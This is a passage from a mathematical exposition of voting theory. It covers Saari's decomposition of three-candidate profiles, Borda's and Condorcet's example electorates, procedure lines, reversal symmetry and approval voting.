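- R_A: (14 − 50)/6 = −6, and R_B: (14 − 50)/6 = −6
- C3: (72 − 42)/6 = 5, and K: 114/6 = 19

Since the Reversal vectors sum to zero, −6R_A − 6R_B is the same as 6R_C, and the profile is

(33, 0, 25, 17, 14, 25) = 3B_A + 5B_B + 6R_C + 5C3 + 19K.

The parts themselves are unique, but their coefficients depend on which vectors one uses. For example, 3B_A + 5B_B equals 2B_B − 3B_C.

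### Why the three rules disagree

Rebuilding the electorate one part at a time shows where each winner comes from. The Kernel part alone has 19 voters for each ranking, so every rule gives a tie. Each row of the table below has 114 voters.

| Parts included | Profile | First places A, B, C | Borda A, B, C | A:B | A:C | B:C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19K + Basic | (22, 17, 14, 16, 21, 24) | 39, 45, 30 | 116, 128, 98 | 53:61 | 63:51 | 67:47 |
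| with 6R_C | (28, 5, 20, 22, 9, 30) | 33, 39, 42 | 116, 128, 98 | 53:61 | 63:51 | 67:47 |
| with 5C3 | (33, 0, 25, 17, 14, 25) | 33, 39, 42 | 116, 128, 98 | 58:56 | 58:56 | 72:42 |

With only the Kernel and Basic parts, all the rules give the ranking BAC. B has the most first places and the highest Borda score, and beats A 61 to 53 and C 67 to 47.

The Reversal part then adds twelve first places to C's total and removes six each from A's and B's. This moves C from the bottom of the plurality count to the top, while the Borda scores and pairwise tallies do not change. C's second places fall from 38 to 14, so most of the 114 voters now rank C either first (42) or last (58).

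The Condorcet part moves five votes in each pairwise contest. It turns A's 53–61 loss to B into a 58–56 win and cuts A's lead over C from twelve votes to two. It does not change the plurality or Borda scores. A beats both B and C only with five copies of C3, since A would tie B with four and C with six. In the representation cube, the Condorcet part moves the outcome parallel to the cyclic axis, from (−8/114, 20/114, −12/114), which lies in the transitivity plane, to (2/114, 30/114, −2/114).

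Since the parts are orthogonal, Pythagoras's theorem makes the squared length of the profile the sum of the squared lengths of its parts. The squared length here is 2,824, the sum of the squares of the six numbers of voters. The Kernel part accounts for 2,166 of this. The other 658 measures how far the electorate is from an even spread over the six rankings, and consists of 432 from the Reversal part, 150 from the Condorcet part and 76 from the Basic part. All the rules agree on the Basic part, but it is the smallest, so the other two can change the winner.

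The same arithmetic can be used to construct an electorate with chosen election results. Saari starts from 2B_C + B_A, which makes every rule rank the candidates CAB. He adds 3R_B to move B from last place to first in the plurality count, and then −2C3 to shift the pairwise votes. The result has negative entries, so he adds 9K, which gives 54 voters with the profile (0, 15, 12, 6, 9, 12). B wins under plurality with 21 first places to C's 18 and A's 15. The Borda ranking is still CAB, with 60, 54 and 48 points. In pairwise votes, A now ties with both rivals, while C beats B by 33 to 21.

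This construction also explains why a plurality ranking guarantees nothing about the pairwise results. Basic and Condorcet parts together can produce any three pairwise margins. Adding a large enough Reversal part can then produce any plurality ranking without changing those margins, and adding copies of K removes the negative entries. The method works for every positional rule except Borda's, because the Reversal part does not affect Borda scores.

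### A unanimous electorate has all four parts

The formula for the 114 voters cannot generally be read as a list of factions, with one group of voters cancelling each other's ballots and another forming a cycle. Some groups do fit that reading. The three voters who hold ABC, BCA and CAB have the profile ½K + ½C3, with no Basic or Reversal part. But the reading fails even for a single voter.

Suppose that six voters all hold the ranking ABC. The conversion matrix gives

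(6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) = 2B_A + B_B − R_B + C3 + K.

All the voters here have the same ranking, so no ballot is the reverse of another and there is no cycle of voters, yet the Reversal and Condorcet parts are not zero. The squares of the profile's entries sum to 36, of which the Kernel part contributes 6, the Basic part 12, the Reversal part 12 and the Condorcet part 6. The Basic part therefore makes up less than half of the profile's difference from an even spread (12 of 30).

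The Reversal and Condorcet parts are needed because the count of six identical ABC ballots does not have the regular form of a Basic count. The plurality scores for A, B and C are 6, 0 and 0, so B and C tie although every voter prefers B to C. The Kernel and Basic parts alone would give 5, 2 and −1, and the Reversal part corrects this by adding 1, −2 and 1. The Condorcet part, C3, corrects the pairwise votes. Without it, A would beat C by 7 votes to −1, because the additive part of an ABC ballot lies outside the cube.

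Saari reads these terms as distortions. In his account, the Condorcet part favours C just enough to shrink A's victory over her, so the pairwise tallies fail to show that A leads C by more than she leads B. This reading treats the additive tallies of the Basic part as the standard for a vote. One can equally say that unanimous votes have reached their limit, since A cannot receive more than all of them. On either reading, the parts are coordinates of the whole profile, like the distances north and east that locate a point on a map. Each of the 114 voters contributes to every part.

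A non-zero Reversal or Condorcet part is not a problem by itself. The Kernel and Basic parts fill only three of the six dimensions, so almost every electorate has something outside them. The result depends on whether the other parts are large enough, and point in the right direction, to overturn the Basic ranking. In the unanimous electorate they are not, and A wins under plurality, Borda and pairwise voting. Antiplurality does worse than these methods, leaving A and B tied with six points each.

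### Why there are exactly four

Saari derived the four parts geometrically. They also follow from two symmetries of ranked ballots, so there is no reason to suspect that he chose the vectors to suit his conclusions.

Renaming the alternatives is one symmetry. If A and B exchange names, ABC ballots become BAC, ACB ballots become BCA, and CAB ballots become CBA, and vice versa. In the order of rankings used here, this reverses the order of the profile's entries. The exchange leaves K unchanged, turns B_A into B_B and R_A into R_B, and changes C3 into −C3. The other renamings also map each of the four subspaces to itself, though they may move vectors within it.

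Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues (2007), in *Voting, the Symmetric Group, and Representation Theory*, study this with representation theory, the branch of algebra that describes how a group of symmetries acts on a space. They split the space of profiles into subspaces that every renaming preserves and that contain no smaller such subspace except zero. For three alternatives, the subspaces have dimensions 1, 2, 2 and 1. The two lines are the Kernel, which renaming leaves unchanged, and the Condorcet line, where swapping two names reverses the sign. Renaming acts the same way on both planes.

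*Voting on Cyclic Orders, Group Theory, and Ballots* (Crisman, Holleran and colleagues, 2022) studies votes on how to seat people round a table, which offers a way to picture the Condorcet line. Round a table, ABC, BCA and CAB are the same seating, and the other three rankings are that seating in the opposite direction. The vector C3 gives 1 to each ranking in one direction and −1 to each in the other. Swapping any two people reverses the direction.

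Swapping two candidates' names shows that the Condorcet part, C3, has no effect on scores under any positional rule. Let x be A's score from C3 under some positional rule. Swapping the names B and C leaves A's score unchanged, because A keeps the same position on every ballot. But the swap turns C3 into −C3, which gives A a score of −x. So x = −x, and x is zero. The same argument works for B and C.

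Daugherty and colleagues obtain this result from Schur's lemma, which implies that a linear rule that treats all candidates alike sends each of these indivisible subspaces either to zero or to a faithful copy of itself. The scores of three candidates form a three-dimensional space, which splits into a line of equal scores and a plane of scores that sum to zero. This space has no line whose sign reverses when two candidates are swapped, so any such rule that produces scores must send the Condorcet part to zero. Pairwise margins also form a three-dimensional space, made up of the transitivity plane and the cyclic axis. Profiles contain two planes of the same type as the transitivity plane, but the space of margins contains only one, so pairwise votes must lose two dimensions of information.

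Each positional rule also keeps one plane and loses another, but the plane it keeps depends on s. Ridenour and Senesi (2016), in *The Euclidean Geometry of Cardinal Welfare Functions*, write a candidate's score as a product of the profile with a fixed vector, multiplying matching entries and adding. They also prove that every linear scoring rule that treats the candidates alike is a positional rule. For A, the fixed vector is (1, 1, s, 0, 0, s), which equals

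½ B_A + (1 − 2s)/6 · R_A + (1 + s)/3 · K.

The vector contains no C3, so the Condorcet part does not affect A's score, as expected from the renaming argument. For plurality, the vector mixes B_A and R_A in the proportion 3 to 1. For the Borda rule, R_A drops out, leaving only B_A. Each value of s therefore has its own plane, tilted between the Basic and Reversal planes, and Daugherty and colleagues prove that the planes of two different positional rules meet only at zero. By the same reasoning, only one positional rule can share its plane with the pairwise votes, which is why the Borda scores are the only positional scores that pairwise tallies determine.

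Renaming alone thus gives no reason to prefer the Basic and Reversal planes to the tilted ones. The symmetry that settles the matter is reversing every ballot, so that ABC becomes CBA and each entry of the profile moves three places. The 114 voters then have the profile (17, 14, 25, 33, 0, 25). Taking half the sum of the old and new profiles, and half their difference, splits the electorate in two:

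(33, 0, 25, 17, 14, 25) = (25, 7, 25, 25, 7, 25) + (8, −7, 0, −8, 7, 0).

The vector (25, 7, 25, 25, 7, 25) stays the same when all the ballots reverse, and it equals 19K + 6R_C. The vector (8, −7, 0, −8, 7, 0) changes sign, and it equals 3B_A + 5B_B + 5C3. None of the tilted planes has this property, because a mixture of B_A and R_A neither stays the same nor merely changes sign. The two symmetries together allow only four parts:

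| | Reversing every ballot changes nothing | Reversing every ballot changes the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Kernel | Condorcet |
| Plane | Reversal | Basic |

Reversing every ballot also changes the sign of every pairwise margin. Pairwise votes therefore depend only on the Basic and Condorcet parts, which together have three dimensions, so the three margins determine both parts completely. The plurality ranking does not always reverse with the ballots. C wins the plurality vote among the 114 voters with 42 first places, and would win again with 58 if every voter reversed her ballot. The Borda ranking would change from BAC to CAB. Daugherty and colleagues note that, for three candidates, the Borda rule is the only positional rule whose ranking always reverses when the ballots do.

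The symmetries explain why the space of profiles divides as it does, but they do not require a voting rule to respect the reversal of ballots. A defender of plurality can argue that first places deserve more weight than last places.

### Which rules respond to which parts

The Condorcet part does not affect rules that use only positional scores, and the Reversal part does not affect rules that use only pairwise votes. The Borda rule can be computed either way, so only the Basic part affects it. All three parts can affect a rule that uses both kinds of count. In a *plurality runoff*, for example, the two candidates with the most first places meet in a pairwise vote, so the Reversal part can change who reaches the second round and the Condorcet part can change who wins it.

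Rules that use pairwise votes differ in how strongly they respond to the parts of a profile. Crisman and Orrison (2015), in *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory*, compare the Borda and Kemeny rules by having both award points to complete rankings. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts voters on the fewest pairs, which is also the one that agrees with them on the most. With three candidates, the number of agreements for each ranking is 9 times its entry in the Kernel part, plus 4 times its entry in the Basic part, plus its entry in the Condorcet part. The Reversal part contributes nothing.

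For the 114 voters, the ranking ABC has entries of 19, 3 and 5 in these parts and scores 171 + 12 + 5 = 188. BAC has entries of 19, 5 and −5 and scores 171 + 20 − 5 = 186. The Kemeny rule therefore returns ABC. The Borda rule in this form gives the Condorcet part no weight, so it returns BAC, the ranking with the largest Basic entry. Crisman and Orrison place the two rules in one family of rules that differ only in the weight of the Condorcet part relative to the Basic part. That weight is zero for Borda and one quarter for Kemeny. The result for the 114 voters changes from BAC to ABC when the weight passes one fifth.

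| Rule | Basic | Reversal | Condorcet | Winner among the 114 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | yes | yes | no | C |
| Antiplurality | yes | yes | no | B |
| Borda | yes | no | no | B |
| Pairwise majority | yes | no | yes | A |
| Copeland | yes | no | yes | A |
| Kemeny | yes | no | yes | A |
| Plurality runoff | yes | yes | yes | B |

The Kernel part has no column because it never changes a ranking. It adds the same amount to every score and leaves every difference in votes unchanged.

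## Borda's twelve voters: why positional rules disagree

The Reversal part of a profile causes every disagreement between positional rules. Its effect is easy to see in an electorate of twelve voters that Saari attributes to Borda:

| Ranking | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Plurality ranks the candidates ABC, with 5, 4 and 3 first-place votes. The pairwise votes give the reverse ranking, since C beats B by 8 to 4 and A by 7 to 5, and B beats A by 7 to 5. The Borda rule also gives CBA, with 15 points for C, 11 for B and 10 for A.

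Borda's printed memoir makes the point with 21 voters, whose profile is (1, 7, 0, 6, 7, 0). A wins the plurality vote with 8 first places to B's 7 and C's 6, although the other 13 voters all rank A last. Borda blamed the split of those 13 votes between B and C. He compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

### Four rankings from the same ballots

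In the twelve-voter profile, A has 5 first places and no second places, B has 4 and 3, and C has 3 and 9. With s points for a second place, their scores are 5, 4 + 3s and 3 + 9s. B and C tie at s = 1/6, A and C tie at s = 2/9, and A and B tie at s = 1/3. The ranking changes only at these three values, all of them well below Borda's 1/2. If a first place earns ten points, raising a second place from one point to four produces four different rankings:

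| Points for each place | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 0 | 50 | 43 | 39 | ABC |
| 10, 2, 0 | 50 | 46 | 48 | ACB |
| 10, 3, 0 | 50 | 49 | 57 | CAB |
| 10, 4, 0 | 50 | 52 | 66 | CBA |

A profile for three candidates can produce at most four rankings without ties as s varies. One candidate's lead over another changes at a constant rate as s grows, so it can change sign only once. There are only three pairs of candidates, so the ranking can switch at most three times. The twelve ballots produce four rankings without ties and three with ties at the switches, for a total of seven of the thirteen possible rankings.

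Borda's own 21 ballots produce only three rankings. If a first place earns 1 point and a second place earns s, then A, B and C score 8, 7 + 7s and 6 + 14s. All three tie at s = 1/7, and the ranking is ABC for smaller s and CBA for larger s. The Academy's summary, printed with the memoir, changes one ballot by giving all eight of A's supporters the ranking ACB. The scores become 8, 7 + 6s and 6 + 15s, and the candidates now tie in pairs, at s = 1/9, 2/15 and 1/6, which raises the number of rankings from three to seven.

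### The procedure line

For each value of s, the candidates' scores from the twelve voters form the point (5, 4 + 3s, 3 + 9s). As s rises from 0 to 1, this point moves in a straight line from the plurality scores (5, 4, 3) to the antiplurality scores (5, 7, 12). Saari calls this segment the *procedure line*. The Borda scores (5, 5½, 7½) lie at its midpoint. Every profile has a procedure line, because each candidate's score is her first-place votes plus s times her second-place votes.

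Saari usually draws the line inside an equilateral triangle with one candidate at each corner. The position of a point shows how the candidates share the total number of points, and the nearer it is to a corner, the higher that candidate ranks. Three lines through the centre mark the ties between pairs, and they cut the triangle into six regions, one for each ranking. The twelve voters give these shares:

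| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 41.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Borda | 27.8% | 30.6% | 41.7% |
| Antiplurality | 20.8% | 29.2% | 50.0% |

Hakula (2021) explains in *Voting and MCDM* that the Borda outcome lies two-thirds of the way from plurality to antiplurality in the triangle. Antiplurality awards twice as many points in total as plurality, so its shares get twice the weight in the average.

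A line that joins a ranking to its reverse must pass the centre of the triangle on one side or the other, unless it runs through the centre as Borda's 21 ballots do. The side determines who can win. The twelve voters' line passes through ABC, ACB, CAB and CBA, so B never wins, while each candidate comes last under some rule. Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, gives an eleven-voter profile, (3, 2, 0, 4, 2, 0), whose line passes the centre on the other side. A scores 5, B scores 2 + 7s and C scores 4 + 4s. A wins when s is below 1/4, C wins between 1/4 and 2/3, and B wins above 2/3, but C never comes last.

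### Where the factor 1 − 2s comes from

Two opposite ballots, ABC and CBA, are enough to make positional rules disagree. A and C each receive one point, and B receives 2s, where s is the number of points for second place. A and C therefore lead B by 1 − 2s, which is 1 under plurality (s = 0) and −1 under antiplurality (s = 1). All three candidates tie only when s = 1/2, the Borda rule.

Every Reversal vector consists of such pairs, because a ranking and its reverse have equal entries in it. The factor 1 − 2s therefore carries over to the whole Reversal part, and the combination aR_A + bR_B changes the scores of A, B and C by

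(1 − 2s) times (2a − b, 2b − a, −a − b).

Saari's conversion matrix splits the twelve-voter profile into

(0, 5, 0, 3, 4, 0) = (−5B_A − 4B_B + 9R_A + 6R_B − 4C3 + 12K)/6.

The parts contribute to the scores as follows:

| Part | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 4 + 4s | 4 + 4s | 4 + 4s |
| Basic | −1 | −½ | 1½ |
| Reversal | 2(1 − 2s) | ½(1 − 2s) | −2½(1 − 2s) |
| Condorcet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 + 3s | 3 + 9s |

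The Basic part ranks the candidates CBA and puts C 2½ points ahead of A. Under plurality, the Reversal part shifts the margin between them 4½ points in A's favor, which reverses the ranking. Under antiplurality, it adds 4½ points to C's lead. The Condorcet part widens B's pairwise victory over A and C's over B by 4/3 of a vote each, and narrows C's victory over A by the same amount. Without the Condorcet part, the pairwise ranking would still be CBA.

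The Reversal part is large because second places are unevenly distributed. All twelve voters put A either first or last, while nine put C second. A candidate's score for any s is her Borda score (with s = 1/2) plus (s − 1/2) times her number of second places. If the candidates had equal numbers of second places, every positional rule would give them the same ranking and the same leads.

### When all positional rules agree

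Hakula reports that all positional rules return the same ranking if plurality and antiplurality agree. One candidate's lead over another under any positional rule is a weighted average of her leads under those two, so if she leads under both, she leads under all of them.

The decomposition gives the same condition in terms of the parts. Let a and b be the coefficients of B_A and B_B, and let a′ and b′ be those of R_A and R_B. A's lead over B is then

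3[(a − b) + (1 − 2s)(a′ − b′)].

As s goes from 0 to 1, the factor 1 − 2s goes from 1 to −1, so the lead keeps its sign for every rule if the Basic gap, a − b, is larger in absolute value than the Reversal gap, a′ − b′. The other pairs work the same way, with 0 as the coefficient for C. By Saari's theorem, if the Basic ranking is ABC, all positional rules return ABC exactly when |a′ − b′| < a − b and |b′| < b.

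If the Reversal gap is larger and points the other way, the two candidates change places where 1 − 2s equals the ratio of the Basic gap to the Reversal gap. The twelve voters fail the test for every pair:

| Pair | Basic gap | Reversal gap | Ratio | Switch at s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | 4/6 | −6/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| C over A | 5/6 | −9/6 | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| B over A | 1/6 | −3/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

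When the two gaps have the same sign, the switch occurs above s = 1/2, so plurality and Borda agree on the pair but antiplurality may disagree.

### Turning the ballots upside down

A voting rule satisfies *reversal symmetry* if reversing every ballot always reverses the outcome. Saari tests this with 16 voters whose profile is (3, 5, 0, 3, 5, 0), meaning that three voters hold ABC, three hold CBA, five hold ACB and five hold BCA. Reversing every ballot leaves this profile unchanged, because each ranking has as many voters as its reverse. Plurality therefore returns ABC both before and after, with 8, 5 and 3 first-place votes for A, B and C, so it violates reversal symmetry.

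A complete tie is the only ranking that is its own reverse, so a rule with reversal symmetry has to declare one here. The Borda rule does, giving each candidate 16 points, and all three pairwise votes end 8:8. The profile contains only Kernel and Reversal parts. Every positional rule satisfies reversal symmetry on the three non-Reversal parts of the decomposition, so only the Reversal part can cause a violation.

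Suppose a ballot gives its first, second and third candidates 1, s and 0 points. Saari proved that reversing every ballot and replacing s by 1 − s always reverses the outcome. The same candidates then receive 0, 1 − s and 1 points, which is one minus what they received before. Each candidate's new total is therefore the number of voters minus her old total, so the ranking reverses. Only the Borda rule (s = 1/2) stays the same when s becomes 1 − s. Plurality becomes antiplurality, so reversing the ballots alone need not reverse the plurality ranking. For example, a candidate with both the most first places and the most last places wins the plurality vote before and after the ballots are reversed.

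Science News' *Election Reversals*, a report on a 2003 article by Saari and Steven Barney, describes such an election among 14 voters and reports that a similar one took place in Saari's former academic department. Seven voters rank Heather first and the other seven rank her last. When the officials misread the ballots and take each last choice for a first choice, Heather still wins, and the other two candidates finish in the same order as before.

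Bubboloni and Gori (2017), in *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence*, say that a rule has *reversal bias* if it can elect the same single winner from a profile and from its reversal. The Borda and Copeland rules never have it, but plurality and antiplurality do when there are enough voters.

Reversal symmetry singles out the Borda rule among positional rules only when there are three alternatives. A positional rule avoids reversal bias if the points for first and last place add up to the same total as the points for second and second-to-last, and so on inwards. With three places, the middle one pairs with itself, so if first place gets 1 point and last gets 0, second must get 1/2, which is the Borda rule. With four places, weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0 meet the condition, but so do weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the rule under which everyone votes for two. Justifying the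 Borda rule for more than three alternatives therefore requires a stronger premise than reversal symmetry.

### Should opposite ballots cancel?

Saari's recommendation of the Borda rule over other positional rules rests on pairing off opponents. If 20 voters prefer A to B and 18 prefer B to A, one can match 18 voters on each side and let the remaining two decide. He extends this to three candidates: a voter with ABC and a voter with CBA hold opposite opinions, so together they should produce a complete tie. If they do, the Reversal part has no effect on the outcome, and Borda is the only positional rule left. (Every positional rule already treats a balanced cycle such as ABC, BCA and CAB as a tie, and whether pairwise rules should do so too is a separate dispute.)

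The geometry proves that, for a positional rule with three candidates, the cancellation of opposite ballots, reversal symmetry and s = 1/2 are equivalent requirements, but not that a rule should meet them. Saari grants that one can probably argue against reversal symmetry. He asks anyone who rejects cancellation to specify what result the ballots ABC and CBA should produce together, and by how wide a margin. If s is below 1/2, A and C tie ahead of B, and if s is above 1/2, B finishes ahead of both.

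Either answer can be defended. The two voters disagree about every pair of candidates, but both rank B between the other two. Saari treats that agreement as irrelevant. A supporter of plurality can reply that A and C each have a voter who ranks them first, while nobody ranks B first, and that an election should find the candidate with the most such support. A supporter of antiplurality can reply that B is the only candidate neither voter ranks last.

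Borda had a different argument for equal spacing. A voter's middle candidate could lie anywhere between the best and the worst, and the ballot doesn't show which she is closer to, so the two steps between ranks should count the same. This argument treats points as estimates of merit. It is less convincing to someone who sees an election as a count of supporters, or who has evidence that voters in a given setting usually feel strongly about only one candidate.

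The choice of s also determines how large a group of voters must be to guarantee that its favorite wins. Suppose a fraction y of the voters rank A first. In the worst case for A, these voters all rank B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last. Per voter, A scores y and B scores 1 − y + sy, so A is sure to win only if y exceeds 1/(2 − s). Borda did this calculation for his own rule and found that a plurality winner is certain to win under it only with more than two-thirds of the votes.

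A similar calculation shows how many last-place votes guarantee that a candidate loses. If a fraction z of the voters rank A last, A scores at most 1 − z, and the two rivals share at least s + z. The higher-scoring rival therefore beats A whenever z exceeds (2 − s)/3.

| Rule | First places that guarantee victory | Last places that rule out victory |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | more than 1/2 | more than 2/3 |
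| Borda | more than 2/3 | more than 1/2 |
| Antiplurality | no share is enough | more than 1/3 |

Plurality is the only positional rule that always elects a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first, but it can also elect one whom almost two-thirds rank last. Antiplurality lets any group larger than a third veto a candidate, but it can reject one whom a majority ranks first. Hamblin's teaching examples include a milder case of this, in which 24 voters have the profile (1, 0, 9, 1, 2, 11) and a second place is worth s = 0.7 points. B has 13 first places and A has only one, but A's 20 second places help her win by 15 points to 14.4. B would win under the Borda rule.

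H. Peyton Young stated cancellation as an axiom about fifty years ago. According to Heckelman and Ragan's *Symmetric Scoring Rules and a New Characterization of the Borda Count* (2021), he proved that only the Borda rule has all five of these properties: decisiveness, neutrality between candidates, reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation. A faithful rule elects the first choice of a lone voter. Young's cancellation requires a complete tie whenever every pairwise vote is a tie, which for three candidates happens only when each ballot has an opposite. Every positional rule with s below 1, including plurality, has the other four properties. Only cancellation separates Borda from these rules, so the theorem gives someone who rejects cancellation no reason to prefer Borda. Heckelman and Ragan add that Young's result applies only when the number of voters can vary. For a fixed number, they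 give a different set of properties that only Borda has among positional rules.

*The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) reports that almost all researchers tend to regard plurality as probably the most defective of the common voting systems. But the philosophers Robert Goodin and Christian List defend it when ballots collect only a single vote from each person. Such ballots don't record second choices, so officials cannot tell ABC from ACB, and the question of cancelling opposite rankings does not arise. Goodin and List's defence does not apply when voters submit full rankings, as they do in Saari's theory.

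Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, start from two principles, respect for majorities and recognition of how strongly people prefer one option to another. They compare voting rules by the expected damage each does to the principle it violates. On this measure, plurality does better than majority rule, which does better than Borda. This ordering is almost the opposite of Saari's because he starts from different principles.

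### Coordinates built around plurality

Saari has also shown that the analysis can start from rules other than Borda's. His *Adopting a Plurality Vote Perspective* (2002) explains how to split a three-alternative profile relative to any chosen rule to identify every possible conflict with that rule. He uses plurality as the example, characterises all the profiles on which it disagrees with other positional and pairwise rules, and casts doubt on a property that plurality's supporters often cite.

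One can make a split of this kind by hand for the twelve voters. Divide each candidate's first places equally between the two rankings that she heads, and put whatever is left into a second vector:

(0, 5, 0, 3, 4, 0) = (2½, 2½, 1½, 1½, 2, 2) + (−2½, 2½, −1½, 1½, 2, −2).

On the first vector, plurality and every other positional rule rank the candidates ABC. The pairwise votes give the same ranking, with A ahead of B by one vote, B ahead of C by one and A ahead of C by two. The second vector has no net first-place votes, so it doesn't affect the plurality ranking. It contains the voters' second choices, which favour C and reverse the Borda and pairwise rankings to CBA.

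In these coordinates, the disturbance affects the Borda rule and others but not plurality. We therefore cannot tell which rule is at fault from a decomposition that assigns all the conflict to one component.

The two splits are not equally good, however. Every positional rule gives the candidates the same ranking and the same leads on a Basic part, whereas only the ranking is constant on the plurality vector, where the leads shrink as s grows, to half their size under antiplurality.

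The rules also discard different components. The Reversal part consists of opposite ballots in equal numbers, but the component that plurality discards need not be balanced. Among the twelve voters, it includes the preference of all five of A's supporters for C over B, of all four of B's for C over A, and of all three of C's for B over A. A defender of plurality has to explain why these preferences should carry no weight, which is harder than explaining why two opposite ballots need not cancel.

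### Approval voting

Under *approval voting*, each voter votes for as many candidates as she likes. With three candidates, she effectively chooses between voting for one and voting for two, since approving of all three has no effect. This amounts to choosing s = 0 or s = 1 for her own ballot, so the same rankings can produce different outcomes.

A always receives 5 votes from the twelve voters, because nobody ranks A second. B receives between 4 and 7, and C between 3 and 12, depending on how many voters approve of their second choices. These outcomes fill a rectangle, and the procedure line is its diagonal. Counting ties, three candidates can be ranked in thirteen ways, and twelve of these can occur. The exception is the strict ranking A > C > B, which would require C's total to lie strictly between 4 and 5. Doubling the electorate makes that ranking possible.

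In *Selecting a voting method*, Saari (2022) uses a 15-voter profile of the same shape to argue that approval voting's results resemble a lottery, although one of the thirteen rankings he counts again requires more voters. He also cites economist Alexander Tabarrok's argument that Ross Perot could have won the 1992 American presidential election under approval voting, and he compares the method to an exam in which students decide how to grade their own answers. He and Jill Van Newenhizen had already attacked approval voting in *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting*.

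The comparison with a lottery assumes that a ranking contains everything relevant about a voter's opinion. But a ranking doesn't show which candidates she finds acceptable, and an approval ballot does. Two electorates with the same rankings but different approvals can therefore hold different opinions, and a rule that elects a different winner in each need not be arbitrary.

The web page *An election identical to its reversal* concludes from the elections of Saari and Barney that voters should rate the candidates with numbers instead of ranking them. A voter who rates three candidates 9.14, 7.43 and 1.12 submits the same ranking as one who rates them 5.00, 0.01 and 0.00. The first voter rates her middle candidate close to her favourite, and the second rates hers almost level with her last choice, but the Borda rule gives both middle candidates half the value of a first place.

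## Condorcet's 81 voters: when Borda rejects the Condorcet winner

Borda's electorates discredit plurality. Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785 contains one that he meant to discredit Borda's own proposal. It has 81 voters:

| Ranking | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 30 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 29 |

A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, and B beats C by 69 to 12. The majority ranking is therefore ABC, with A as the Condorcet winner. The Borda rule elects B, who has 109 points to A's 101 and C's 33.

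Changing the value of a second place does not help A, because of the way the places are distributed:

| Candidate | First places | Second places | Last places | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 39 | 11 | 31 + 39s |
| B | 39 | 31 | 11 | 39 + 31s |
| C | 11 | 11 | 59 | 11 + 11s |

A and B have the same number of last places, but B has eight more first places and A has eight more second places. With 1 point for a first place, s for a second and 0 for a last, B leads by 8(1 − s) points, which is positive whenever a first place is worth more than a second. Under antiplurality (s = 1), A and B tie with 70 points each. C is last under every rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, A could win outright only if second choices earned more points than first choices. Condorcet's example therefore counts against every rule that awards points by position, not just those with equally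 spaced points.

### The nearest point on the transitivity plane

The 81 voters lie at the point (1/81, 57/81, −39/81) in the representation cube. Its signs are (+, +, −), which place it in the cone for ABC. The coordinates sum to 19/81, so the cyclic part is a third of that, 19/243, in each coordinate. Subtracting it gives

(3, 171, −117)/243 − (19, 19, 19)/243 = (−16, 152, −136)/243.

The signs are now (−, +, −), which correspond to the Borda ranking, BAC. The cyclic part adds 6⅓ votes to A's margin over B, to B's margin over C and to C's margin over A. Without it, A would lose to B by 5⅓ votes instead of winning by one.

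The subtraction always yields the Borda ranking, and the remaining coordinates also give the sizes of the Borda leads. A's centered Borda score, divided by the number of voters, is x_AB − x_CA, because x_AC = −x_CA. B's is x_BC − x_AB. The difference between them is

2x_AB − x_BC − x_CA = 3x_AB − (x_AB + x_BC + x_CA) = 3(x_AB − t),

where t is the cyclic part. The coordinate that remains after the subtraction, x_AB − t, is therefore one third of A's lead over B in centered Borda scores per voter. For Condorcet's electorate the centered scores are 40 for A, 56 for B and −96 for C. A trails B by 16, and 16/81 divided by 3 is 16/243, as above.

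The cyclic axis is perpendicular to the transitivity plane, so the Borda outcome q_T is also the point of the plane nearest to the actual outcome q. This point is the *orthogonal projection* of q onto the plane. Saari pictures a balloon centred at q that grows until it touches the plane at q_T, which gives the Borda ranking. For the 81 voters, the balloon's radius at contact is 19√3/243, or about 0.135.

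Suppose we give each candidate a score and estimate each pairwise margin by the difference between the two candidates' scores. The Borda scores, suitably scaled, minimise the sum of the squared errors over the three contests. Here the error is 6⅓ votes in each contest.

*Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* uses this fact to argue for the Borda rule. Any rule that gives each candidate a score produces an additive outcome, and Borda's is the additive outcome closest to the voters' pairwise preferences. The theorem holds for any number of alternatives, but it supports Borda only if the result should be additive. Someone who wants only a consistent ranking has no reason to move Condorcet's point, since it already lies in the transitive region. Saari goes further and blames the conflict on a defect in pairwise voting, a claim that *Why the count de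 Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* disputes.

### Why the projection can cross into another cone

Condorcet's point is only 1/81, or about 0.012, from the wall of its cone where A and B tie (x_AB = 0), and eleven times as far from the transitivity plane. The perpendicular path from the point to the plane runs parallel to the cyclic axis, so it changes all three margins at the same rate. It can cross the wall because the wall and the plane meet at an angle of about 55 degrees; if they met at a right angle, the path would run parallel to the wall. A small margin can therefore reach zero long before the path reaches the plane. Here x_AB reaches zero when each margin has changed by 3/243, and the path reaches the plane only when each has changed by 19/243.

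The Borda rule has walls of its own. By the formula above, A and B have equal Borda scores when

2x_AB = x_BC + x_CA.

The Borda wall for A and B contains the whole cyclic axis and is perpendicular to the transitivity plane. It crosses the majority wall for A and B in a line that lies in the plane, and the two walls diverge on either side of the plane. The two rules disagree about A and B for outcomes between the walls. In Condorcet's electorate, measured in votes, 2x_AB is 2 and x_BC + x_CA is 57 − 39 = 18. Since 2 is positive but less than 18, A is on the winning side of the majority wall and the losing side of the Borda wall.

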